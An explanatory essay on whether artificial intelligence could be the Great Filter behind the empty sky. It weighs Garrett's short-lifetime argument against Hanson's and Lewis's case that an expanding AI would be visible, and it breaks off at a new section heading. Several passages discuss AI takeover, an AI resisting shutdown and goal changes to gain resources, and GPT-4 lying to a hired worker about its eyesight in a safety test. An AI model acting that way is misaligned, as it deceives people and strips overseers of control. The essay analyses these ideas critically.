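# Could artificial intelligence be the Great Filter?

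## What the Great Filter is and what AI would have to do to be it

The Great Filter is whatever makes it very unlikely that lifeless matter will become a lasting civilization that spreads visibly through space. The economist Robin Hanson introduced the phrase in his essay *The Great Filter* (1998). Hanson observed that space near Earth looks dead, and inferred that at least one step between lifeless matter and a civilization that fills its galaxy must be very hard. He asked how many of the hard steps humanity still has ahead of it. Some writers now suspect that artificial intelligence (AI) is one of them. The astronomer Michael Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, proposes that civilizations tend to build machines that destroy them within a couple of centuries.

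### The chain of steps

Over lunch in 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked where everybody was. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, give the reasoning behind his question: even slow ships could cross the Milky Way in about 100 million years, and the galaxy is about 10 billion years old. A spacefaring species that arose early would have had plenty of time to reach Earth, yet there is no trace of one here. The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the apparently many chances for intelligent life and the absence of any sign of it.

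(Not everyone feels the tension. Mills and colleagues note that most people who search for alien signals find their lack of success unsurprising, because they have covered so little of the ground. Hanson's argument needs the emptiness to be real, at least where civilizations that rebuild the places they reach are concerned.)

Hanson lays out a path from dead matter to visible expansion, and says that the list is incomplete:

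1. a suitable star system, with organic chemicals
2. something that reproduces, such as RNA, a chemical relative of DNA
3. simple single-celled life
4. complex single-celled life
5. sexual reproduction
6. many-celled life
7. animals with big brains that use tools
8. humanity's present stage
9. a "colonization explosion"

A planet has to pass every step, so the chances multiply. If there are N starting places, and p₁ to p₉ are the chances of passing each step after passing the earlier ones, the expected number of expanding civilizations is N × p₁ × p₂ × … × p₉. An empty sky is strong evidence that this number is not much more than one.

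Suppose a galaxy has a million suitable planets, and each must pass four steps to produce a civilization. If each step has a one in ten chance, about a hundred planets should succeed. If three steps have a one in two chance and the fourth has a one in a billion chance, the expected number falls to about 0.0001, so a single step can leave the galaxy almost certainly empty. Several less improbable steps can also do this. Four steps with a one in a hundred chance each leave an expected 0.01 civilizations, although none of them is extremely unlikely by itself.

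The filter has to be much bigger, because the part of the universe whose history could have reached us contains, by Hanson's count, a billion trillion stars (10²¹). He considers eleven steps: nine hard biological ones, having the right planet around the right star, and humanity not destroying itself soon. If each step reduces the number of candidates by an average factor of a hundred, together they reduce it by a factor of 10²², leaving an expected 0.1 civilizations. If all the steps were equally hard, humanity's chance of not destroying itself soon would be about one per cent. Hanson offers this as an illustration and thinks that most of the filter probably lies in biology.

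The philosopher Kent Peacock (2018), in *Fermi and Lotka*, goes further in spreading the filter out. He knows of no single lethal effect that could work with near-total efficiency at the same stage on virtually every habitable planet. He suggests that species are worn down by a long series of threats, with the number of survivors falling as an inverse power of the number of threats. That decline looks too slow to produce a Great Filter. With the constants he uses to illustrate it (0.6 divided by the square of the number of threats), six species in a thousand would survive ten threats, and the odds of survival would not fall to one in 10²¹ until a species had faced some 24 billion. If the threats were independent and each killed half of the species it struck, seventy would be enough to reach those odds. Peacock's doubt that any single threat could kill so universally is harder to dismiss,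 and it applies to AI, which would have to be such a threat to be the Great Filter.

### Early filters, late filters and Mars

An early filter lies before humanity's present stage, and a late filter lies after it. In *Where Are They?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008) says a step is a good candidate for an early filter if it happened only once on Earth and took a very long time even after its prerequisites were in place. The origin of life seems to fit, as does the move from simple cells to complex ones with a nucleus, which took about 1.8 billion years. Sight and flight do not fit, since both evolved several times.

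We can't conclude that getting through all this is easy just because Earth did it. Everyone who asks the question lives on a planet that got through, whether such planets are common or one in a million billion.

The timing of events on Earth is also a poor guide to how hard each step was. Hanson imagines someone who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, when the locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. The hour nearly always runs out first. In the rare cases where all five locks open, the ten-hour and hundred-hour locks each take about 0.24 hours on average. Similarly, a planet that completes every step in time will show much the same record whether a given step was hard or extremely hard.

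Mills and colleagues doubt that there were any hard steps. A step may look unique because the other lineages that took it died out, or because the first to take it crowded out later ones. The long delays may reflect slow changes in the planet, such as the build-up of oxygen, that had to come first. They present this as a testable alternative to the older view, not a refutation of it. If they are right and the sky really is empty of other civilizations, the improbability must lie in the other steps on the list, most of which are in the future.

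That trade-off is why Bostrom hopes Mars is sterile. The product of all the factors must be small enough to explain the empty sky, so evidence that one factor is large means another must be small. If life began independently on two planets in one solar system, it must begin easily and must have done so millions of times across the galaxy, so the origin of life could not be the filter. A fossil of something more complex would rule out more of the early steps, and the remains of a vertebrate-like creature would be, in Bostrom's words, "by far the worst news ever printed on a newspaper cover".

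The argument depends on life having arisen independently on the two planets. As Hanson points out, if a rock carried life from one to the other, we would know little more than before. A lifeless Mars would not show that we are safe, either. *Observational Constraints on the Great Filter* (Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Schwieterman, 2020) notes that there may be several improbable steps, so even if life rarely begins, another filter could lie between intelligence and interstellar expansion.

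The evidence for life on Mars is so far inconclusive. JPL's *NASA Says Mars Rover Discovered Potential Biosignature Last Year* (2025) announced in September 2025 a possible sign of ancient microbes in a rock sample that the Perseverance rover had taken from a dry riverbed. A closer study of the carbon in that rock favoured neither a biological nor a non-biological origin, according to Geo.tv's *Nasa rover takes a closer look at organic carbon on Mars* (2026). Researchers want to study the sample in a laboratory on Earth, but Exame's *Nasa encontra possível pista de vida em Marte* (2026) notes that NASA's 2026 budget proposal pointed to the end of the programme that would have fetched it.

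### Some terms for AI

Bostrom thinks the most likely late filter is a technology that virtually every advanced civilization discovers and that almost always ruins the civilization that discovers it. His list of dangers includes superintelligent AI (AI that exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking) with destructive goals.

A misaligned AI pursues something its makers did not want, which can happen without malice or malfunction. Suppose a hospital trains a system to keep recorded waiting times short, and the system learns to leave patients off the record. It scores well on the measure it was given but doesn't do what its makers meant. In a hospital, someone would notice and correct it. The fear is that a superintelligent system would have a similar mismatch and people could no longer correct it. The forum post *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI",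 an older term for much the same thing) summarizes the worry in three steps: AI will soon far surpass people in every domain, it will then quickly displace them as the dominant force on Earth, and almost any AI, even one its makers meant to be kind, will turn out bad for human flourishing.

Goal-directedness is how consistently a system uses its abilities to bring about a particular result, over time and despite obstacles. It comes in degrees and differs from ability. A chess program plays superbly but does nothing to stop someone from unplugging it. A settler who crosses an ocean to start a farm, and replants after every flood, may be worse at chess but is far more goal-directed. The difference matters because an AI might wreck a civilization through a single catastrophic error, but building a fleet of starships after everyone has died would take sustained effort towards one goal.

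### Why the death of the makers is not enough

Hanson's filter is an obstacle to anything that expands and lasts, including machines. His list of likely colonists includes self-reproducing machine intelligences, each weighing less than a kilogram. He adds that if there are other paths to expansion, the filter must be even larger, since it has to block those too. Bostrom likewise expects that self-replicating probes would do most of the colonizing. These are AI-controlled spacecraft that build copies of themselves from material they find at their destination.

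If an AI kills its makers and then spreads from star to star, that planet has still passed the filter, because the filter is meant to explain an empty sky. *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* quotes Hanson's conclusion that the disaster can't be an unfriendly super-AI, "because that should be visible".

For AI to explain the silence, the disaster must have a silent outcome, one after which nothing from that planet becomes visible from other stars. The machines might perish too. Garrett describes a war in which AI-driven weapons set off a nuclear exchange that destroys both the makers and their machines. In Dougan's *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations* (2026), the users die out through falling birth rates, and their machines, which never become conscious and remain tools, then stop working. Or the machines might survive and escape notice. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry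 and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) raises the possibility that AI-run industry would send out quiet probes and archives.

In the table below, "die" also covers makers who live on but can never expand.

| Outcome | What remains to be seen | Empty sky? |
|---|---|---|
| Makers survive and expand | A spreading civilization | No |
| Makers die and their AI expands | A spreading population of machines | No |
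| Makers and AI both perish | At most, ruins on one world | Yes |
| Makers die and their AI stays home or unseen | Machines in one planetary system, or probes too faint to notice | Yes, unless telescopes pick up traces of the machines |

Haqq-Misra and colleagues point out that astronomers could still look for technosignatures (observable traces of technology) from a civilization that never left its own star, which is why the reservation in the last row matters.

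### The four conditions

AI can be the main filter only if nearly all civilizations that get as far as humanity end up in the bottom two rows. For that to happen, an AI disaster must strike nearly all of them before they begin to expand, destroy or permanently cripple them, and leave nothing visible.

To be the Great Filter, a disaster must permanently stop a civilization from spreading through space, which rules out much of what people ordinarily mean by collapse. Bostrom points out that some planets are billions of years older than Earth. Their inhabitants could have collapsed and recovered a thousand times and still arrived here hundreds of millions of years ago. But the disaster need not kill anyone. A world government that permanently banned interstellar travel would be enough, and Hanson counts a permanent ban on colonization alongside self-destruction.

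Hanson argues that once colonists have spread beyond the reach of any single disaster, only another expanding civilization should be able to stop them, since others would soon resettle whatever they lost. An AI that turned on its makers after that point would come too late to explain why we see no other civilizations. Garrett's proposal therefore assumes that superintelligence arrives well before a civilization has a secure foothold on other planets.

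To be the Great Filter, an AI would have to stay invisible for a very long time. Bostrom notes that a civilization with no wish to expand might change its mind after fifty thousand years, a delay too short to matter. Likewise, an AI that stayed quietly on its home planet for a million years and then launched probes would belong in the second row of the table, with the expanders.

If many civilizations reach humanity's stage, AI can be the Great Filter only if it stops almost all of them from expanding and does not expand itself. Suppose a thousand civilizations in a galaxy reach that stage, their fates are independent, and each has a chance s that it or its machines expand. The chance that neither civilizations nor machines expand is then (1 − s)¹⁰⁰⁰. If s is 1 per cent, that chance is about one in 23,000, so an AI that stopped expansion from 99 of every 100 civilizations would still not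 explain an empty galaxy. If s is 0.1 per cent, the chance is 37 per cent, and s has to fall to 0.01 per cent before an empty galaxy becomes 90 per cent likely.

If fewer civilizations reach humanity's stage, AI does not have to silence as large a share of them to be the last step in the filter. If only three ever get that far, a disaster that silences nine in ten has a 73 per cent chance of silencing all three. But in that case the early steps have done most of the filtering, and AI has only removed the few civilizations that remained. Hanson makes a similar point about the whole visible universe, arguing that even if only one world in a million at our stage avoided war or ecological ruin, most of the filter would remain to be explained.

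The quantity s also has two parts, the chance that the makers escape and the chance that they die but their AI expands. Both have to be tiny. Suppose AI destroys 9,999 of every 10,000 civilizations, but one in a hundred of the AIs responsible spreads among the stars. Then s is back at about one per cent, and the galaxy is almost certainly full of machines.

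## The argument that AI keeps technological civilizations short-lived

Garrett's paper in Acta Astronautica proposes that the speed of AI progress explains why we have detected no other civilizations. He assumes that other technical civilizations arise in the Milky Way, and that all of them develop AI, and later superintelligence, early in their technical history. He then argues that they would not survive it.

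### From fast AI to a short life

The argument depends on AI advancing faster than space settlement. Better AI comes mostly from computation and data, and AI systems can help improve themselves. Settling another planet takes a lot of energy, materials that can withstand harsh conditions, and solutions to unsolved medical problems. Garrett thinks superintelligence could arrive within a few decades, while a self-sustaining settlement on another planet may take many decades, possibly centuries. He expects superintelligence to come first in every civilization, while all its members still live on one planet.

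The civilization can then end in the AI-driven nuclear war mentioned earlier, possibly before any AI is superintelligent. Or a superintelligence may arrive that no longer needs its makers. Keeping them alive would use energy and space it could put to other purposes, and it could kill them with an engineered virus. Garrett thinks that merging brains with machines would not give the AI a reason to preserve its makers, because bodies need a lot of upkeep and wear out quickly.

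On this account, other civilizations can detect a species only from the time it starts using radio until AI destroys it. Garrett puts that lifetime, L, at 100 to 200 years. In a popular version of the argument, The Conversation's *AI may be to blame for our failure to make contact*, he reasons that humanity became able to exchange interstellar signals in about 1960 and superintelligence might arrive in about 2040, so the typical lifetime may be less than 100 years.

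So one end of the interval used for L is a forecast about a single planet rather than a measurement, and Garrett applies the result to the whole Galaxy. A reader commenting on Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) complained that Garrett had assumed his conclusion. That is a bit harsh, but Garrett gives reasons why AI might destroy a civilization without giving any that would make it nearly certain. He comes closest when he calls it "probable" that all civilizations will badly misjudge the effects of AI, because technology has never moved so fast. Centauri Dreams objects that this judgement relies too much on our own outlook.

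The race may also be closer than it looked in 2024. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* cites a chip factory that SpaceX, Tesla and xAI announced in March 2026, with roughly 80 per cent of its computing capacity meant for orbit, and SpaceX's plans for up to a million data-centre satellites. These are commercial ambitions, and an orbiting data centre is far from a self-sufficient settlement on Mars, but they tie progress in AI to progress in space industry. If other civilizations do the same, their machines may become established in space before they do.

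### The Drake equation

To compare a lifetime with what radio searches have found, Garrett uses the Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake proposed in 1961. It works like an estimate of population. A town with ten births a year, whose inhabitants all live for eighty years, will have about 800 inhabitants. Similarly, the number of civilizations using radio at any one time is the rate at which they appear multiplied by how long they last:

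N = R* × fp × ne × fl × fi × ft × L

- N is the number of civilizations in the Galaxy that are using radio at a given time.
- R* is the average number of stars that form in the Galaxy each year.
- fp is the share of stars that have planets.
- ne is the average number of planets suitable for life in each of those systems.
- fl is the share of suitable planets on which life begins.
- fi is the share of living planets on which intelligence evolves.
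- ft is the share of those that develop advanced technology.
- L is the number of years for which a civilization uses radio.

Garrett puts the product of the first three factors at about 0.1, or one new suitable planet every ten years. For the product of the next three he also uses 0.1, which he describes as the highly optimistic figure that astronomers often assume. Biologists, he says, suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller. Multiplying the two gives 0.01 a year, or one new civilization a century, so N is about 0.01 × L. A lifetime of 100 years gives one civilization at a time, and 200 years gives two. Radio telescopes look at only a small patch of sky at once, so with one or two transmitters in the whole Galaxy we should expect to hear nothing.

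L is an average, though, and a few long-lived civilizations can raise it greatly. Suppose 999 civilizations in every 1,000 die after 200 years, and the other one transmits for ten million years. The average lifetime is then about 10,000 years, and N is about 100. For the argument to work, AI has to destroy nearly all civilizations within two centuries, not just the typical one.

Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, point out more general weaknesses in the Drake equation. Astronomers can observe only three of its seven factors, so it can produce almost any answer. It also gives a steady average where the real number would change over time, and it ignores distance. Their model follows planets from no life to primitive life, intelligent life and then a "Space Age". They use it to estimate the probability that a signal would have reached Earth in the roughly 65 years that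 we have been able to receive one. Even with many habitable planets, the median probability across a wide range of assumptions was below 42 per cent. If planets generally need about 4.5 billion years to reach the Space Age, as Earth did, it was below 6 per cent. On those figures, we don't need a filter, AI or otherwise, to explain why we haven't detected a signal. The model doesn't resolve Hanson's puzzle, which concerns civilizations that spread, because it counts only signals.

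### The same number without a disaster

Even if L is 100 to 200 years, the Drake equation has no term for why a civilization stops transmitting, so nuclear war, a plague or a change of radio equipment would all give the same N.

A year after the AI paper, Garrett reached the same estimate without assuming that civilizations die out. *Blink and you'll miss it* (Garrett 2025) replaces L with a "detection window", the period during which a civilization uses technology that our instruments can pick up. With the same factor of 0.01 and a window of 100 to 200 years, the result is again one or two detectable civilizations. In this scenario, AI has moved civilizations beyond the kinds of technology we know how to look for, and they might be numerous and very old.

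The window comes from a short calculation. Let a civilization's technology grow exponentially at a rate α, and let our instruments detect levels between Kmin and Kmax. The time it spends in that range is

τ = ln(Kmax / Kmin) / α

If the top of the range is a million times the bottom, the logarithm is about 14. In *SETI's blind spot*, Garrett (2026) calculates about 500 years if technology doubles every 25 years, about 100 years if it doubles every five, and 20 years or less at the pace he imagines for self-improving machines. He allows that long-lived beacons or huge structures in space could stay visible for much longer.

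Earth has already been through this kind of change. Garrett describes how a small number of powerful narrowband transmitters dominated the planet's radio output from about 1930 to 1990. Since then, many weak, broadband digital devices have taken over. An alien astronomer who knew only that the powerful transmissions lasted 60 years could put L = 60 into the equation, get N = 0.6, and conclude that something destroys civilizations early, even though ours outlasted those transmissions.

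The heise online article *Extraterrestrial Civilizations' Communication Undetectable for Too Short a Time?* notes that nobody can currently confirm or falsify either of Garrett's theories. A Drake estimate can show that short detectable lifetimes are consistent with silence, but not that AI shortens them or even that they are short, because N would also be small if life or intelligence arose more rarely.

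### How long could civilizations last?

The physicists Sohrab Rahvar and Shahin Rouhani work in the opposite direction, from the silence to a limit on lifetimes. Their university, in Sharif University of Technology's *Sharif University Professors Publish Paper in Prestigious Journal*, reports that the work appeared in Monthly Notices of the Royal Astronomical Society Letters. Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, assume about a million Earth-like planets, each able to support life for about five billion years. If a share f of them produce one technological civilization each, the number alive at the same time is

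N = 1,000,000 × f × L / 5,000,000,000

In the most optimistic case, every planet succeeds and f is 1. L must then be at most 5,000 years for N to be no more than one.

The 5,000-year limit is at least 25 times Garrett's figure for a civilization's lifetime, and the difference comes entirely from how often civilizations appear. If no more than one exists at a time on average, their average lifetime can't exceed the average time between one appearing and the next. That time is 5,000 years in Rahvar and Rouhani's calculation, and using Garrett's rate of one civilization every 100 years would lower the limit to 100 years. If only one in a million of Rahvar and Rouhani's planets ever produced a technological civilization, the limit would be five billion years, which is too long to be a meaningful limit.

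Rahvar and Rouhani also ask how long two civilizations would need to find each other. They estimate that one travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take about 200,000 years to reach the other, while a radio signal needs about 100,000 years to cross the Galaxy. Civilizations that lasted between 5,000 and 100,000 years could therefore exist at the same time and never meet. They stress that all these figures are upper limits, not predictions of how long civilizations last. They mention AI only in a list of possible causes of extinction that also includes asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war.

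However, they are too confident in the evidence from radio silence. They write that our view of the Galaxy covers its entire history over the past 100,000 years, but we see each star at only one moment in that period. If a civilization 1,000 light years away stopped transmitting 20,000 years ago, its last signal passed Earth 19,000 years ago, before anyone could detect it. Spahn and Teufl allow for this by counting a signal only if it arrives while people can detect it. With that correction, radio silence is much weaker evidence against long-lived civilizations.

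### Why suspect AI in particular?

None of this singles out AI. Mark Bailey, who teaches at the National Intelligence University in the United States, tries to do so by elimination in *Could AI be the Great Filter?* (2023), a paper written for intelligence analysts.

He starts with natural disasters, citing an estimate that they have less than a 1 in 14,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any given year, and probably less than 1 in 87,000. Over 200 years that comes to at most 1.4 per cent, and probably less than 0.25 per cent, so natural disasters are unlikely to be what kills almost everyone within two centuries. He thinks climate change is slow enough for an intelligent species to respond. Nuclear weapons are hard to build, their owners fear retaliation, and humanity has so far lived with them. AI is spreading quickly and its makers don't fully understand it, so he considers it the leading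 candidate.

But Bailey hasn't eliminated the early filters. He rejects the idea that life rarely begins on the grounds that we should assume Earth is typical. But Earth would look the same to us even if life were rare. Bailey relies on this kind of selection effect when he warns that we underestimate past catastrophes because nobody is around to study the ones that killed everyone.

Bailey's case against AI borrows two claims from Bostrom. The first is that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine might have no goals we would recognize as good. The second, instrumental convergence, is that very different final goals give an agent the same intermediate ones, such as survival and resources. Bailey adds a comparison with the Neanderthals, who fared badly once they shared the planet with modern humans. As evidence from an actual system, he cites a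 safety test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 hired a worker online to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and claimed to have poor eyesight when the worker asked if it was a robot. The test shows that a model can deceive someone to get a task done, but it is weak evidence about the fate of every civilization in the Galaxy.

The larger difficulty is that instrumental convergence also applies beyond an AI's home planet. An AI that would take resources from its makers has much the same reason to take them from the next star. Bailey accepts this, and suggests that the filter might be the AI offspring of the first civilization to build one, now moving through space and killing any biological rivals that reveal themselves. That would filter out every other civilization, but the first would still have produced exactly the kind of expansion that the Great Filter is supposed to prevent. Bailey also says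 that finding an alien AI with no trace of its biological makers would strengthen the case for AI as a cause of the filter. Such a discovery would support the idea that AIs outlive their makers, but it would also mean that at least one AI had become visible, which would weaken AI as an explanation for why we see no sign of alien civilizations.

### A hundred million chances

Garrett has the same difficulty. L is the number of years in which the makers use radio, so it stops increasing when they die, whatever their machines do next. He writes that a post-biological civilization would be "especially well-adapted to space exploration" and might spread through the Galaxy. He takes the absence of any such civilization as further support for a Great Filter, and in his conclusion he refers to disasters that destroy both the makers and their machines.

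A nuclear war might do that. But the superintelligence in his other scenario no longer depends on its makers by the time it kills them, and he doesn't explain why it would then fail. Centauri Dreams and Hanson both object that such machines should be visible.

Garrett's own numbers show how serious the objection is. At 0.01 civilizations a year, a galaxy 10 billion years old has produced

0.01 × 10,000,000,000 = 100,000,000 civilizations

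If s is again the chance that a civilization leaves an expanding successor, living or machine, the chance that none of 100 million civilizations does is (1 − s)^100,000,000. For at least an even chance of an empty Galaxy, s must be no more than ln 2 / 100,000,000, or about 7 in a billion. For at least a 90 per cent chance, s must be no more than about one in a billion.

The calculation no longer includes L. Shorter lifetimes make civilizations' signals harder to detect, but they don't reduce the number of civilizations that have had the chance to build something that spreads.

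The result changes little if the early Galaxy produced no civilizations. Counting only the last five billion years leaves 50 million civilizations, and s can rise to 14 in a billion. Many planets have had enough time to produce one. *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026) gives the average age of rocky planets in the Galaxy as about 7 billion years, some 2.5 billion more than Earth's. The most recent civilizations may still be on their way, but this also makes little difference. Slow ships could cross the Galaxy in 100 million years, and leaving out the civilizations that arose in that period removes only one per cent of the original total.

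The optimistic guess about biology does make a difference. The table uses Garrett's rate of one new suitable planet every ten years and varies only the share of those planets that produce a technical civilization.

| Share of suitable planets that produce a technical civilization | Civilizations in 10 billion years | Largest share that can leave an expanding successor, for an even chance of an empty Galaxy |
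|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 (Garrett's figure) | 100 million | 7 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 7 in 10 million |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 7 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 | No limit, since the one is humanity |

Garrett's argument has a difficulty under either estimate. If the optimistic figure is right, AI can explain the silence only if it wipes out almost every civilization that builds it and the machines die out too. If the figures he attributes to biologists are right, AI could destroy a much smaller share of civilizations, but it would no longer be the main filter.

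The deadline for the disaster may also be earlier than the settlement of other planets. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) sets it at the point when a civilization develops self-replicating probes, which need AI to work. So AI must become dangerous enough to end a civilization before anyone uses it to launch a probe.

### Regulation and other planets

Garrett wants governments to regulate AI and humanity to settle more than one planet, both as soon as possible. Bailey goes further on regulation and calls for a global moratorium on some kinds of AI research. Garrett also says that regulating AI will be very difficult, if not impossible, because countries have different priorities, some would bend the rules for military advantage, researchers are scattered worldwide, and the technology changes faster than the law.

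Effective regulation would have to be almost impossible for AI to be the filter he describes. If each of his 100 million civilizations had a one in a million chance of regulating AI well enough to survive and expand, about a hundred would have done so. Regulation is worth recommending because it might work, but the more likely it is to work, the less well AI explains the silence. AI could still be dangerous enough to need regulation without being the Great Filter.

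Settling other planets is supposed to spread the risk. Garrett suggests that if an AI destroyed one settlement, the others could learn from the disaster, and that people could test advanced AI at remote outposts, away from everyone else.

The usual objection is that a hostile superintelligence could follow settlers to other planets. Business Insider, citing the New York Times, reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, made this point to Elon Musk, who hopes to move a million people to Mars. *Security among the stars*, an appraisal of space settlement as protection against extinction, likewise concludes that spreading to other planets would reduce the danger from supervolcanoes but not from rogue AI. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, describes the risk from misaligned AI as "almost completely correlated" between planets.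 The same essay questions this. An AI that spread as a signal would need a receiver at the other end, and a settlement could cut its links with Earth, though it might still face an AI that came by spacecraft.

Whether the settlers escape the superintelligence, though, makes little difference to explaining why the sky looks empty. If they escape, their civilization has survived AI and can keep expanding. If the superintelligence crosses space to kill them, it has already left its home planet and has the means to go further.

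## The argument that a surviving AI would spread and be seen

Hanson's objection that a hostile superintelligence should be visible owes much to Katja Grace. In 2010 she had just finished an undergraduate thesis at the Australian National University on what the filter implies for our future. Hanson, in Overcoming Bias' *Beware future filters*, credits her with pointing out that an AI powerful enough to leave a visible mark on the universe can't be part of a future filter, because "we'd see the paperclips out there". (The paperclips come from a stock example of misaligned AI, a machine that tries to make as many paperclips as it can and turns everything within reach into them.)

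*SIA says AI is no big threat* explains what this means for Earth. Suppose an AI built here escapes control and reorganizes much of the reachable universe. No other visible star seems to have produced such an AI, so the unlikely steps toward one must all be steps that Earth has already taken. Anyone who expects such an AI must therefore believe in an early filter.

Gregory Lewis, in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*, uses this to argue that the filter can't be ahead of us if an expanding AI is the main danger to civilizations at our stage. If the filter is ahead, many civilizations reach our stage and hardly any produce an expanding AI, so such an AI can't be the main danger they face. Conversely, if it is the main danger, few civilizations can have reached our stage. When Lewis first posted the argument in 2012, as *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in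 the comments that it had always been a standard belief at the Singularity Institute, where he worked on the dangers of AI, that hostile AI "exacerbates, and certainly does not explain, the question of the Great Filter".

Hanson then asked which dangers were left. By his count, more than 10²⁰ stars are in view and none has produced a visible civilization. If even a tenth of the filter, measured in powers of ten, lies ahead of us, humanity has less than a one in a hundred chance of ever starting a wave of colonization. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and a world government that ends growth could each lower our chances that much. So could runaway nanotechnology, but only if it spread slowly, for the same reason that rules out an expanding AI.

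### The premises

The argument has five premises:

1. An AI that can defeat its makers is highly capable.
2. Most goals that such an AI might have would reward it for gaining more matter and energy, including what lies around other stars.
3. A highly capable AI can cross interstellar space and build there.
4. If it did so on a large scale, we would be able to see the results.
5. We see nothing of the kind.

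It follows that few AIs, if any, have outlived their makers close enough for us to detect. If such AIs had destroyed many civilizations, we should see signs of them in the sky.

AI could still be very dangerous if this conclusion is right. Lewis gives the example of a planet with a one in a googol (10¹⁰⁰) chance of producing intelligent life, which then has a one in ten chance of surviving the arrival of superintelligence. Nine in ten civilizations that reached superintelligence would die, but the sky would be empty because intelligent life hardly ever arose.

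Lewis also notes that an AI expanding in our direction might have wiped us out before we could see it. So the last two premises have a local version, in which expanding machines would have made Earth unfit for us, but we are here. This version relies on an assumption about what machines do to the planets they reach and doesn't require telescope observations.

Both versions are older than Grace's posts. *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* (2016) credits Michael Hart with the first published argument, in 1975, that aliens don't exist because they aren't here. In 1980 Frank Tipler replaced Hart's biological colonists with machines, each "a self-replicating universal constructor with intelligence comparable to the human level". A civilization destroyed by a superintelligence has already built the intelligent part of Tipler's probe, so the third premise is easier to accept if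 AI is the filter.

### Why would a machine need another star?

The second premise rests on instrumental convergence, which Bailey used to explain why an AI might turn on its makers. Whatever a machine's goal is, it will usually be more likely to achieve it if it keeps running, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. It will also do better if nobody changes that goal and if it has more energy, materials and computing power. For example, more electricity could help both a machine that proves theorems and one that makes paperclips, even though their final goals are unrelated.

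The same argument gives a machine with an open-ended goal a reason to expand beyond its planet. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. Almost all of the power from the machine's own star would likewise be unused, and the Galaxy has at least a hundred billion other stars.

But an AI could have a reason to take over its planet and no reason to leave it. If its goal concerns only what happens on Earth over the next century, killing its makers might help, but a star a thousand light years away is useless to it because nothing it sends there can produce a result in time. A commenter on Lewis's post suggests that a machine might instead wirehead, meaning that it seizes control of its own reward signal, and then have no need to collect resources quickly outside its planetary system.

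Hanson (2023) has doubts about how such an AI would arise. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, he questions whether an AI becomes an agent just by becoming capable, and whether its values would usually change much as it does. He gives much less than a one per cent chance to the scenario in which a single project's AI makes a sudden leap in ability and its owners fail to notice the change in its values. An AI that wasn't an agent might still cause a catastrophe, but instrumental convergence wouldn't push it to spread into space.

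The argument against AI as the main filter, however, doesn't require most goals to lead an AI to spread. If many AIs have outlived their makers, a few with a use for other stars would be enough to spread widely and be seen. A defender of the AI filter would need to explain why practically all of them stay in their home systems, whatever they were built to do.

### What the journey would cost

*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* works through the case of a 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light, or about 3 million metres a second. Its energy of motion is

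½ × 10 × (3,000,000)² = 4.5 × 10¹³ joules

A square kilometre of space near Earth receives that much energy from sunlight in about nine hours, and humanity uses the same amount every two or three seconds.

At that speed, a probe takes 10,000 years to travel 100 light years and about 10 million years to cross the Galaxy, a thousandth of the Galaxy's age. One launch a year for 10,000 years would cover the roughly 10,000 target systems within 100 light years. The paper estimates that if each successful probe built two or three more, there would be between a million and a billion probes within a few million years.

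Earlier estimates differ by a factor of about 300. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) gives Hart's figure as 650,000 years at a tenth of the speed of light, with an upper limit of 2 million years. For the same top speed, *Cosmological thinking* (2010) reports Tipler's estimate as 200 million years. Tipler's estimate implies that the front advances at an average of one two-thousandth of the speed of light, which leaves plenty of time for stops. Even the longest estimate is only 2 per cent of 10 billion years.

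The energy figure leaves out the engine, which is the harder problem. A rocket has to carry its propellant, and the amount grows exponentially with the speed it must reach. Chemical exhaust leaves at about 4.5 kilometres a second, so a chemical rocket would need a launch mass roughly 10²⁹⁰ times that of the probe to reach 1 per cent of the speed of light. The observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. If the exhaust left at 1 per cent of the speed of light, the rocket could reach that speed and stop again with a launch mass of 7.4 kilograms for each kilogram that arrived. The estimate therefore depends on nuclear engines or on sails pushed by beams of light, and nobody has sent a craft to another star with either.

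Building copies at the destination may be even harder. One commenter on Lewis's post suggests that the smallest industry able to sustain itself, including its mining, recycling and expertise, may be too big to fit in a starship. Civilizations would then expand only as far as they could send spare parts. Centauri Dreams quotes the engineer Alex Ellery, who considers self-replicating machines feasible. He has 3D-printed electric motors and thinks machines could make them from material available in every star system, but a probe would also have to make its own computers.

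Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that no intelligent species would build self-replicating probes. They calculated that if the number of probes grew exponentially, one probe's descendants could convert the whole mass of the Galaxy into copies of themselves within 2 million years, so any species clever enough to build such a machine would see the danger and refuse. That danger might deter cautious makers, but it would do less to deter a machine that had already escaped them, unless the machine also saw its own copies as a threat. Sagan and Newman also suggested that some civilizations might send out probes to hunt the others, but a study that Kipping (2026) cites in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* found that the hunters generally don't reduce the population by much.

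In other models, colonization can bypass some regions for a long time if probes have a limited range or settlers pass over poor worlds. Earth might be in one of those regions. Kipping thinks machines would be less likely to pass over worlds, because they don't need a pleasant climate.

### From one galaxy to the next

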